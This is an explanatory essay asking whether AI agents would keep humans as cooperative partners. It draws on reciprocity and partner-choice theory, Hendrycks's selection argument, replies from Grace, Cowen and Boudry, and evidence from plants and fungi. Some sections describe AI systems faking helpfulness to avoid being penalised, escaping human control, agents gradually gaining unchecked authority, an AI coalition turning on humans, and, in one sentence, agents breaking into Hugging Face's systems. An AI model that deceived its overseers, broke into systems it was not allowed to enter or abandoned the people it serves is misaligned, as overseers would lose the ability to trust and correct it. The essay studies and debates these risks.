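# Would AI agents keep humans as partners? Reciprocity, reputation and partner choice

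## How reciprocity, reputation and partner choice sustain cooperation

In biology and economics, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else gains. People cooperate with relatives, but also with colleagues, customers and strangers. Since the 1970s, researchers have explained much of this cooperation outside the family by what the helper gets back. In direct reciprocity, the person helped may return the favour later. In indirect reciprocity, third parties may hear of the help and treat the helper well. In partner choice, people who can choose whom to deal with tend to keep helpful partners and leave unhelpful ones. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and can deal with other parties, either for a person or on its own account. Whether such agents would keep cooperating with humans who had little to offer them depends partly on what each mechanism requires.

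### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses its simplest form. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, player A's payoffs are these:

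| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| A defects | 3 | 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A loses 1 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting. Either way, A ends up 1 better off by defecting, which is the amount A would have given up to cooperate. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

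The same thing happens in a population where nobody reasons. Nowak treats payoffs as fitness, the rate at which a type of player reproduces, whether genetically or culturally. Suppose 51 of 101 players are cooperators and everyone meets everyone else equally often. A cooperator meets 50 cooperators among the other 100 players and averages 0.5 per meeting, while a defector meets 51 and averages 1.53. Unless something changes these averages, defectors multiply faster until no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls to 0, compared with 2 in a population of only cooperators.

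### Direct reciprocity

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that repeated meetings could sustain cooperation, and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton expressed the idea in game theory in 1981. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 1/2 gives two rounds on average. Suppose also that B plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that Axelrod held among strategies sent in by other scientists.

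If A plays tit-for-tat as well, the two cooperate throughout and A expects (b − c)/(1 − δ). If A always defects, A collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating is the better policy when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c > b − δb, and therefore

δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. At δ = 1/2, reciprocating earns 4 and defecting earns 3. At δ = 1/4, defecting still earns 3, but reciprocating earns only about 2.7. The threshold is the same for a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating. That player saves c now and loses b in the next round, if there is one. So cooperation holds when the help expected next round, δb, is worth more than the c saved by not helping now.

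The condition guarantees only that a player who always defects cannot do better where nearly everyone already reciprocates. Nowak notes that stronger kinds of success need a somewhat higher δ. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain than to start. With these numbers, δ must exceed 1/2 for reciprocators to win from an even split with defectors. When selection is weak, δ must exceed 3/5 for a lone reciprocator to have better odds of taking over a population of defectors than a variant with no advantage.

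Reciprocity is also fragile. When players make mistakes, one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, two times in three here. The evidence for reciprocity among animals is thin, though biologists at first hoped to find it everywhere. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, cite a review of animal societies that found firm cases to be rare. They also describe an experiment in which pairs of blue jays failed to learn cooperation when the rewards followed a prisoner's dilemma, but learned it when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the other bird did. Reciprocity can work where the inequality holds, but whether it does depends on the players having a rule that makes use of it.

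### Indirect reciprocity

People often help others they will never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled how such help could survive. In their simulation, each of 100 players had a public score that started at zero. Players were paired at random, one as possible donor and the other as recipient. A donor gained a point for helping and lost one for refusing. Each player had a fixed threshold and helped only recipients whose score reached it. Players had 2.5 encounters per generation on average, so the same two almost never met twice, and at the end of each generation they left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In the run that Nowak and Sigmund report, helping added 1 to the recipient's payoff and took 0.1 from the donor's. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero,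 meaning they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

That outcome did not last once the model allowed mutations. Players who help everybody gradually spread among the discriminating ones, since the two do equally well when there are no defectors to refuse. Defectors then returned, because these players helped them too, until discriminating players drove the defectors out and the cycle began again.

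The condition for this kind of cooperation has the same form as the one for repeated meetings. Let q be the probability that a player knows the other's reputation, and let cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Two cooperators who meet get b − c each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets b only if its reputation has not reached that cooperator, so b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators do better when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

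q > c/b.

At q = 1/2 a cooperator gets 2 and a defector 1.5, but at q = 1/4 the defector does better, with 2.25. The condition resembles δ > c/b because both δ and q are the chance that a defection has consequences for the defector, through the next meeting in the case of δ and through news of the defection in the case of q. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, found that the payoff tables behind Nowak's rules for direct and indirect reciprocity are identical. This corrected Ito and Tanimoto (2018), *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, which had reported them as different.

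A record of someone's past acts is of little use without a way to judge which acts deserve a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's scoring takes a point from anyone who refuses help, even a player who refuses to help a known defector. Later work, such as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), therefore treats the assessment rule, which observers use to update reputations, as a separate part of the model.

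### Partner choice

In the repeated game, neither player can leave. If A defects, B can only punish A by withholding help in the next round or, in richer models, by imposing a further penalty. B stays in the relationship and makes defection less rewarding, and the two carry on if A reforms. B also loses something by punishing, either the gains from cooperating in that round or the effort spent on the penalty. Nowak does not count punishment as a mechanism in its own right, since every evolutionary model of it up to 2006 relied on another mechanism, such as reputation.

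When B leaves instead, B ends the relationship and takes the next exchange to somebody else. B need not want to teach A anything, and may lose very little if another partner is close at hand. A's loss depends on whom A can find as a replacement, so it can be ruinous in one setting and trivial in another. Client fish on coral reefs respond in both ways. They visit cleaner fish to have their parasites removed, and Leimar and McNamara note that when a cleaner bites off healthy mucus instead, the client either swims away or chases the cleaner.

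Partner choice can also hurt a partner who has done nothing wrong. Suppose A cooperates faithfully and B gains 2 points a round. If a newcomer offers B 2.5, B has a reason to switch, provided the extra half-point a round will add up to more than B loses by switching. Under tit-for-tat, B would keep cooperating as long as A did. Leimar and McNamara point out that in a biological market, where organisms choose among competing trading partners, exchange can continue without anyone punishing cheats.

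Freedom to leave does not always favour cooperators, though. A defector who can move on after every round takes 3 from each new partner, while a pair that stays together earns 2 each. Leimar and McNamara describe models in which switching makes cheating more profitable in this way. Cooperation recovers if players become better at spotting cheats or lose some payoff when they change partners. Nowak reports that when players can also decline to play, some cooperation usually persists, but its level rises and falls over time.

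### What counts as a return

In each mechanism, the helper helps because it gets something in return. Under direct reciprocity the return comes from the partner, and under indirect reciprocity it comes from observers. Under partner choice, the return is keeping a good partner or attracting a better one. The partner's welfare, rights or past services matter only to the extent that they affect the return.

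In the symmetrical game, b stands for both what A's help is worth to B and what B's help is worth to A, but only the second affects A's decision. Suppose A gives up 1 to save B's life, and the best B can do in return is worth 0.5 to A. The threshold for A is then 1/0.5 = 2, which no probability can reach. Nowak writes that direct reciprocity works only if both individuals can help.

Indirect reciprocity can reward people for helping someone who will never return the help, because the reward comes from others. Nowak gives the example of donations to charities that will never donate back. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a player whom chance never picks as a donor keeps a score of zero, and players with a threshold of zero still help it. But they help because a refusal would count against them. If observers stopped caring how others treated such a player, that reason to help would disappear, even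 though the player's own record had not changed.

People who cooperate need not be thinking about returns. Trivers gave much of his attention to the emotions that might underpin reciprocity among humans, and someone who feels gratitude or guilt can reciprocate without calculating the benefit.

### Calculation and selection

This last point matters for AI agents because the thresholds could govern their conduct in two ways. An agent could estimate how likely it is to deal with a person again, how much that person will contribute and how far word of its conduct will travel, and cooperate when it expects to gain more than it gives up. Selection could also produce agents that follow the thresholds without estimating anything. People and firms copy some agents, deploy them widely and fund their successors, and they drop others. If cooperative agents bring in more, they spread. Nowak and Sigmund's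 simulated players were of this second kind, each with a fixed threshold.

An agent that cooperates because it expects a return can stop as soon as its estimate changes, and it can treat one customer well and the next badly. A disposition to cooperate that selection has produced is less precise but more stable. Leimar and McNamara observe that organisms may rely on simple rules that work reasonably well in a complicated world, instead of finding the best move in each situation, and such rules carry over into cases where they bring no benefit. For example, people leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. An AI agent that had acquired a general habit of dealing fairly with people might keep to it with a person who had nothing to offer.

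The steadiness has a limit, because if fair dealing with humans stopped benefiting agents on average, variants without the habit would spread. Humans could then lose their cooperative partners without any agent deciding to abandon them. How quickly this happened would depend on how often people replace agents and who replaces them. As long as humans choose which agents to copy and fund, an agent can prosper just because people approve of how it treats them. If agents are selected by revenue instead, treating people decently helps an agent only if it brings in revenue.

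### Whose gains

Nearly all AI agents today act for a human principal, the person or firm whose instructions they carry out. If an agent buying flour for a bakery pays the mill promptly and overlooks a late delivery, the bakery bears the cost and gets the benefit of a reliable supplier. The relevant δ is the chance that the bakery and the mill trade again, which stays the same if the bakery replaces its agent. Any reciprocity is between the humans at either end. The agent serves the bakery because its developers trained it to follow instructions, and the bakery does not have to return favours to keep that service.

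An independent agent would keep its own gains, in money, computing power or freedom to act, and use them for its own ends. For such an agent, b is whatever humans can give it. If b shrinks far enough, none of the thresholds above is met, and the agent would need some other reason to help humans. The question of humans' worth as partners arises mainly for independent agents, which might stop cooperating with humans, as Dan Hendrycks has argued they would.

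A delegate can come to act much like an independent agent without ever gaining goals of its own. Suppose the baker stops reading the agent's reports and leaves it a standing order to keep costs down. The mill once gave the bakery credit through a bad winter, and the baker would have stayed with it for that reason, but the agent compares prices and changes supplier. Although the baker is still formally in charge of the account, the miller is now dealing with an agent that considers only what the bakery stands to gain from the mill in future.

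## The argument that AI agents would stop cooperating with humans

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve much as organisms do. Natural selection acts on any population in which members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already fit that description, because developers build many versions, base new versions on old ones and abandon those that few people use. Hendrycks expects selfish versions to win out, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

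Humans evolved too, and they cooperate a great deal, so Hendrycks considers whether each of the mechanisms that made them cooperative would work between AIs and humans. He argues that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs. An AI about as capable as a person might gain by exchanging favours with people, but a far more capable one would get too little back to make helping worthwhile. AIs could still be useful to one another, and Hendrycks thinks reciprocity might well develop among them while humans were "left out in the cold".

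### The five premises

Hendrycks makes this argument in a single paragraph. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI agents keep up only cooperation that pays them.
2. What humans can give AI agents will shrink to very little.
3. Other AI agents will be better partners than humans.
4. Leaving humans will cost AI agents little.
5. No third party will penalise AI agents for leaving.

If all five hold, AI agents will stop cooperating with humans. Hendrycks states the first three, though not all in the same place or equally strongly.

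His most explicit claim is that humans will have little to give. He bases this on differences in ability. Computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, and an AI can copy itself perfectly, while a person takes about 20 years to raise and educate. He also considers whether AIs would keep humans around because varied groups make better decisions. He replies that although a jury may be more accurate than a single expert, a jury of adults and toddlers is not.

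Hendrycks says that AIs could benefit from cooperating with one another. In his discussion of group selection, he adds that groups consisting only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans added something. This gives an agent a reason to drop a person only if dealing with that person uses up something it could spend on another AI. Hendrycks also supposes that AIs could maintain thousands or even millions of relationships at once, while people manage 100 to 200. An agent with that much capacity might keep a poor partner alongside its good ones, as long as the dealings were worth more than the computing power they used. Economists study this as comparative advantage, the idea that a party can be worth trading with even if it is worse at every task.

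The premise that agents keep up only cooperation that benefits them is broader than Hendrycks's claim about reciprocity, which is that a rational agent will help *for the sake of reciprocity* only if it expects the help to be worth it later. An agent might still help for other reasons, which the rest of his paper tries to rule out. He argues that kin selection would make AIs favour one another, and that an AI might work out what is right and not do it. But he grants that a habit or a cultural expectation can take the place of calculation, and he thinks developers could build an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. He worries that selection would wear such constraints away.

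Hendrycks does not discuss what an agent would lose if it stopped cooperating with humans. He expects that eventually nothing will depend on humans, in which case it would lose nothing. But an agent might find that AIs were better partners long before then, while it still ran on hardware that people owned, powered and repaired.

Hendrycks also leaves out third parties. He discusses indirect reciprocity, in which the reward comes from observers, but asks only whether humans could benefit AIs. If other AIs preferred to deal with agents that treated humans fairly, dropping humans could be a mistake even when humans had nothing to offer. One of his own remedies would create such a third party, an "AI Leviathan", which is a coalition of cooperating AIs strong enough to restrain any selfish one. He warns that the coalition might turn against humans, and that humans would find it hard to keep a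 place in it because they would have so little to offer.

These omissions matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent gains v_H per round from dealing with a person, and would gain v_A by putting the same resources into dealing with another AI. Leaving the person costs it K once, plus R in business lost with third parties who disapprove. If the continuation probability δ is the same with either partner, leaving pays when

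(v_A − v_H)/(1 − δ) > K + R.

With v_H = 0.5, v_A = 2 and δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 15. If the agent gains nothing from the person, the left-hand side rises only to 20, so an agent that would lose 25 by leaving would still stay. The argument therefore requires K and R to be small, as well as humans having little to give.

### Ravens and ants

To make the conclusion plausible, Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because people and ravens have no strong reciprocal relationship. The difference in ability is large, but it may not be the reason, since people also can't tell a raven what they would like it to do or agree on a price with it. People and ravens also never began to cooperate, so a closer comparison would be with a partner who was once useful and then stopped being useful.

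Similarly, when someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with humans, someone else may reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people who say this are wrong about why we don't. They assume that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take anything they did want. Grace lists many things ants could do in trade: clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry adhesive to a crack in a pipe, or leave a house when asked. People can get almost none of this by force.

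Grace then estimates what the ants would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5, since the ants might want more than bare subsistence to give up foraging. In return they might clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony of meat ants can strip an animal carcass in weeks, which she works out at about 70 grams a day for a 1.5-kilogram animal. She guesses that the cafeteria's crumbs weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if the job took a person more than nine minutes.

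These are rough guesses. Grace does not say how many ants were in the colony that stripped the carcass, and scattered crumbs may be harder to collect than meat. However, she chose the cafeteria as an example where ants have little advantage over people, and she expects them to do better inside pipes. The guesses would have to be far off for a million ants to be unable to do any work worth $5 a day.

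Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. People cannot explain the job or make the ants understand that payment will follow, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a commitment it made five minutes earlier. Humans and AIs do not have this problem. An AI might have many ideas that no human could follow, but two sides can make a deal without sharing all their ideas. Even a simple deal in which ants left the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden would benefit both people and ants.

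Grace's argument also weakens the raven comparison, since people cannot bargain with ravens either. In both cases, the lack of trade does not show that the weaker party has nothing to offer. But she does not claim that humans will always have something to offer. Ants can do many things that people cannot, and she accepts that at some point there may be nothing humans can do that AIs cannot. Humans would then be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She adds that AI systems might become very powerful well before they could do everything humans do, so people would still have some niche uses for a while. Even someone with no useful skills might be worth paying to move out of the way.

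### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the form of the argument. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he could not see why Hendrycks, who by his account put the chance of doom above 80%, found a chain of verbal reasoning so convincing. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one that included two simple points.

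Cowen argued that, at least in the early days of AI, humans will reproduce and recommend the systems that please them. People already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous language model, and liked the image generator Midjourney 5. AIs would therefore evolve to please people for a while. Cowen acknowledged that some buyers might want ruthless agents, but pointed out that most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant.

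His other point is that humans can offer AIs contracts that tie pay to results. If an AI did not mind risk, Cowen suggested, humans might get results from it as good as if they could watch everything it did. The usual reasoning in economics is that someone who hires an agent can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep the proceeds, so that the agent bears the full loss from its own slacking. An AI that disliked risk would work less than it should, but would still do a fair amount. If it did no work, people could stop investing in it. Such contracts work only while humans have something the AI wants. Cowen limited both points to an early period, so they do not contradict Hendrycks's claim about a later one. The two disagree about whether what evolves in the early period would last.

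*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AIs as lineages, each consisting of many copies that share a model and hardware. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or puts everything into making more copies. With probability p, a failure strikes the whole lineage at once. Humans then restore helpful copies with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s, and the lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself. If s = 1/2, humans treat the two kinds alike.

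In that case, helping dies out. Helpful copies may make humanity richer and better able to support AIs, but unhelpful lineages get the same support without helping. AIs' dependence on humans is not enough to protect humans, because selection favors helping only if helpful lineages receive more than the others.

Rewards of the kind Cowen had in mind can change this. Suppose that in ordinary times humans also give the copies they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of normal output. Helping then takes over completely when

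(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

If helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, and humans reward nine in ten helpful copies but only one in ten unhelpful ones, a reward equal to an eighth of normal output is enough to make up for those resources.

Without those rewards, AIs would help humans only as insurance against failures. Lo and Zhao show that the share of helpful acts then cannot exceed p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, that is one in five, even if humans always restore the right copies. The share falls to zero once the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches p/((1 − p)c), or about 0.20, of what humans can do for it. Humans would still be about five times better at repairing the AIs than the AIs themselves, but the AIs would no longer benefit from helping them. On this model, Hendrycks's argument requires less than he claims, because cooperation can fail while humans still have a lot to offer. Lo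 and Zhao describe such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of p, c or the other parameters.

### Humans as the present selectors

At present, people decide which AI systems multiply. A developer trains several candidate models, tests them, and releases some. Buyers choose among those, and their payments fund the next round of training. Rival firms copy whatever sells, and regulators can ban a product. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

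The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a summary of an article he wrote with Simon Friederich, that this makes AI systems domesticated. Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as Hendrycks's argument requires, but most are friendly because breeders would not breed from dogs that bit people. Boudry thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that AI developers are selecting against selfishness. He adds that even hostile governments would not want an AI that turned on its makers.

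Buyers, however, reward agents for serving the buyers' own interests. A shop owner may be pleased with an agent that squeezes every supplier, and the suppliers have no say in whether the owner renews the subscription. Boudry answers the worry about competition by arguing that airlines became much safer because passengers wanted safety. But an unsafe plane endangers the airline's own customers, whereas the person an AI agent treats badly may not be its customer.

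Buyers can also judge systems only by what they see. Hendrycks notes that a system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Lo and Zhao model a case in which humans reduce the copying of systems they judge unhelpful, and one judgement in ten is wrong. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control altogether by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts copying by between about 12% and 56%. Openly unhelpful systems do better if the penalty is smaller, and fakers do better if it is larger, because genuinely helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and fakers never are.

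Selection by humans would end if AI systems could multiply without human approval. Hendrycks describes how this might happen gradually. A firm checks its agent's work closely at first, but after months or years without a correction it stops, because checking is slow and its rivals have stopped too. The firm gives the agent broader goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Once AIs also run the projects that develop new AIs, people have less influence over the next generation. Boudry agrees that AIs competing in a truly Darwinian environment could become dangerous, but sees no sign that such an environment will arise soon.

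People could also remain in charge but stop choosing AIs carefully. Checking how AIs behave takes effort, while better-behaved AIs also benefit people who never check. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check therefore become less common, unless they benefit enough personally from checking.

How long AI systems would keep behaving well after human control ended depends on how people then treated them. Lo and Zhao calculate that if people treated all systems alike, and helping reduced a lineage's copying by 5% each training cycle, a lineage that always helped would shrink to about 8% of its former size relative to one that never helped after 50 cycles, or 25 years at two cycles a year. In simulations where people went on favouring helpful copies after failures, at least 87% of acts on average were still helpful in the first human generation, but the share eventually fell to between 20% and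 48%. Early figures would therefore look reassuring whether or not the good conduct lasted.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

Researchers can test whether agents keep cooperating only when it benefits them. They could let an agent work with a partner for some time, then remove any observers and the partner's ability to reciprocate, and see whether the agent kept helping. Unrewarded help has already been reported. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *Alignment by Socialization* that an independent investigation also found refusals, and cooperation that did not benefit the agents providing it. Such behaviour would be stronger evidence if it persisted through many rounds of copying and retraining.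 In Brennan and colleagues' proposed model, agents learn to behave in the ways their environment rewards. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo this learning, though it takes longer the more experience the agent has had.

The most useful data for testing the claim that humans will have little to give would be on what AI agents, and the firms that run them, continue to buy from people as the systems improve, and at what price. Data on how often AI systems recover from failures without human help would also be relevant, because in Lo and Zhao's model helping stops being worthwhile early on.

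Comparing all-AI teams with mixed teams on the same work would show whether AIs are better partners than humans, provided the researchers counted the cost of human time and the delays from working with people. They would also need to know whether dealing with people leaves agents with less computing power for dealing with AIs, or whether the agents have capacity to spare.

How much an AI agent would lose if it stopped cooperating with humans depends on how much of what it uses comes through people and how long that would take to replace. A strike or an outage that cut off one of those supplies would give a rough measure of the loss.

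To test how third parties would respond, researchers could let AI agents choose partners whose past conduct was visible, and see whether they avoided partners that had treated humans badly. The result would be most informative if the choosing agents had no human owners to please.

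## How partners are valued and dropped in nature and among people

Hendrycks expects AI agents to leave humans partly because other AIs will be better partners. If he is right, an agent could stop cooperating with a person who still has something useful to offer. Since the early 1990s, biologists have studied how organisms from bacteria to primates compare partners. They have also studied what happens to a partner when its contribution becomes easy to find elsewhere.

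### Biological markets

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein set out biological market theory in two papers in 1994 and 1995. They divided cooperating organisms into classes of traders, each supplying something that benefits the other. Many plants, for instance, give carbon to fungi in their roots and get phosphorus back. Traders in one class compete for partners in the other by offering more or accepting less. How much carbon a fungus gets for its phosphorus therefore depends on how many other fungi supply the same plant.

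Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, use a basket of cherries to explain why a trade that would benefit both sides can still fall through. The buyer would get fruit and the farmer money, but the buyer may refuse because another seller has a better offer or because they can easily pick cherries themselves. With two sellers, the buyer turns one down only because one basket is enough, and might buy from both if they wanted two.

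Organisms can choose partners without thinking. The Hawaiian bobtail squid carries bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from animals below. The squid expels 90 to 95% of the bacteria every day. It also gets rid of those that stay dark, though biologists do not fully understand how. Yucca plants abort flowers in which their pollinating moths have laid too many eggs. Hammerstein and Noë contrast the growing evidence for partner choice with the thin evidence for reciprocity among animals, though they have an interest in the theory they founded.

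An individual can favor better partners without dropping the worse ones. Hammerstein and Noë describe a model, published in 2014, in which plants and fungi can each collect both carbon and phosphorus, and each individual trades with several partners at once. The more of a resource an individual has, the less it gains from extra. In one stable arrangement, each individual divides what it gives in proportion to what it receives. A fungus that supplies a tenth of the phosphorus a plant gets from its partners then receives a tenth of the carbon the plant gives out, so a poor contributor gets little but is not dropped. In the model, trade survives only if each individual has enough competitors in its own class. Experiments have confirmed that plants and fungi that supply more also receive more, though by 2016 nobody had shown that the exchange is exactly proportional. An AI agent that kept people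 on alongside better partners might similarly give them small returns for small contributions.

The models in market theory leave out force. Hammerstein and Noë say that they excluded it to keep the models simple, although theft and coercion are common on real markets. To mate, for example, a primate may groom a partner or use force. The theory therefore describes how AI agents might treat people only where the agents cannot simply take what people have.

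### Ability, willingness and replaceability

A partner's value depends on how much the partner could give, what share of that they would give, and how close the next-best partner comes. Call the partner's ability A and their willingness w, a fraction between 0 and 1. The expected gift is wA. If the best available substitute would give w′A′, then keeping the partner is worth

wA − w′A′

more than letting them go, leaving aside the cost of changing partners. Willingness and ability multiply, so someone who gives half of a small sum can be a better partner than someone who gives a tiny part of a large one. But w cannot exceed 1, while there is no fixed limit on ability, so generosity can make up for low ability only to a certain point.

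In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) recruited American workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave 298 of them, the "dictators", either $2.50 or $0.50. Each dictator sent either a half or a fifth of the money to another worker. A further 489 workers, the "choosers", then saw what two dictators had done and picked one to receive money from in a second game, or said that they had no preference. Before choosing, they learned that there was either a 10% or a 50% chance that rich dictators would become poor and poor ones rich.

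In the comparison that interested Raihani and Barclay most, one dictator was rich and had sent a fifth ($0.50), and the other was poor and had sent half ($0.25). If both sent the same share again, a chooser could expect $0.46 from the rich dictator when wealth was stable, because 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $0.10 = $0.46. The other expected payments follow in the same way. There were 99 choosers in each condition:

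| Chance that wealth changes | Expected from rich, stingy | Expected from poor, fair | Chose rich, stingy | Chose poor, fair | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37.3% | 49.5% | 13.1% |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12.1% | 73.7% | 14.1% |

When wealth was stable, 57.0% of choosers with a preference picked the poor, fair dictator over the rich, stingy one, even though the fair dictator could be expected to pay 11 cents less. When wealth was unstable, the fair dictator could be expected to pay more, and 85.9% picked that dictator. Chance could explain the difference between 57.0% and an even split, but choosers who cared only about money would all have picked the rich dictator. The choosers did pay attention to wealth, since about 90% of those with a preference picked the richer of two fair dictators when wealth was stable. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some choosers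 gave up money to punish the stingy dictator, whom they may have expected to miss the second game.

Choosers were right to treat fairness as a lasting trait, as 268 of the 298 dictators sent the same share both times. Raihani and Barclay also cite a study of the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, in which hunters who shared a larger proportion of their catch had the most hunting partners, even if others were more skilled. Luck affects any one hunt, so a person's generosity may be a better guide to what they will bring home and share.

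These findings would be encouraging for humans if AI agents chose partners in the same way, but they may not hold when partners are very unequal. The rich dictators had five times as much as the poor ones, so the stingy gift of $0.50 was equal to everything a poor dictator had. With a wider gap, a poor partner who gave away every cent would have given less than a rich partner who gave a fifth. Raihani and Barclay say it is unclear how people would choose if the difference were much larger. The fair partner's advantage was also greatest when the poor might soon be rich, a prospect that people whose abilities are falling behind those of AI systems don't offer.

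### Plants that gave up their fungi

If a partner's contribution becomes easy to get in another way, an organism could drop the partner, replace it, or keep it on worse terms. Plants provide a long record of how such partnerships last or end. The roots of most land plants host arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, whose fine threads spread through the soil and bring back phosphorus the roots cannot reach. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) gathered records of 3,736 species of seed plants and used the plants' family tree to estimate when their ancestors had these fungi. The partnership is probably as old as seed plants, and many lineages have kept it for more than 350 million years. About 25 lineages lost it completely.

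Werner and colleagues then looked for substitutes for the fungi. About 820 of the species can partner with other fungi or with bacteria that supply nitrogen. Another 109 get nutrients without such a partner, by eating insects, living off other plants or fungi, or growing dense clusters of fine roots. Plants stayed without the original fungi over evolutionary time only if they had one of these substitutes. Otherwise lineages tended to return to the partnership, and in the fitted model they did so about ten times as fast as they left it. The results held even when they assumed that a quarter of the records were wrong.

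Some plant lineages evolved a substitute first and lost the fungi once they no longer depended on them. Others lost the fungi first and evolved a substitute soon afterwards. Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, found that insect-eating plants had lost the fungi either before they became carnivorous or at about the same time. One species, *Roridula gorgonias*, still has both. That is unusual, as Werner and colleagues found that plants with both the fungi and a substitute tended not to keep both.

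Werner and colleagues found that plants with neither the fungi nor a known substitute had all reached that state within the last 30 million years. But *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* (2026) dates the loss in the cabbage family to between 88 and 97 million years ago, and tests whether plants like these have fungal partners that biologists had overlooked. When the plants grew beside a neighbour that supported the original fungi, they took up a little nitrogen and phosphorus from the fungi, but grew no better and sometimes worse. Some other lineages have regained fungal partners after losing them, according to *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*.

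These studies can only include plants that survived. Lineages that lost their fungi and found no substitute may have died out, so the studies are not evidence that plants kept their fungi until they could survive without them. AI agents might also leave humans too early and suffer for it, but that would do little to help the humans. When plants had a substitute, though, the partnership usually ended for good, even after hundreds of millions of years.

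### What fertiliser did to clover's bacteria

Clover and other legumes get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules on the roots and receive carbon in exchange. Fertiliser gives the plants nitrogen without the bacteria. In 2015, Dylan Weese, Katy Heath and colleagues reported how more than 20 years of fertiliser had affected this partnership in six Michigan fields, each with one fertilised plot and one that had never been fertilised. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*, the team grew legumes in a greenhouse with rhizobia from both kinds of plot. Plants with rhizobia from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass. The same families of bacteria lived in both kinds of plot, so the old partners had become less useful rather than being replaced by newcomers.

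After 33 years of fertiliser, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), who included some of the same researchers, tested the plots again in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*. They grew clover with whole soil from the plots, because earlier tests with single strains had shown a much smaller effect than soil did. Clover with soil from the fertilised plots grew 55% less above ground. Its main bacterial partner was about a third as common in that soil, and many of the plants without it formed no nodules. The bacteria that did form nodules were also worse for the clover, because a set of genes that makes them poor partners was more than 28 times as common among them.

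Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half the loss to good partners becoming rarer and half to partners becoming worse, but their estimates are less even. A change of one standard deviation in the main partner's abundance was associated with a change of 0.44 standard deviations in growth, compared with 0.25 for poor genes. The data were too noisy to show that the two effects differed in size, and the effect of poor genes fell just short of statistical significance.

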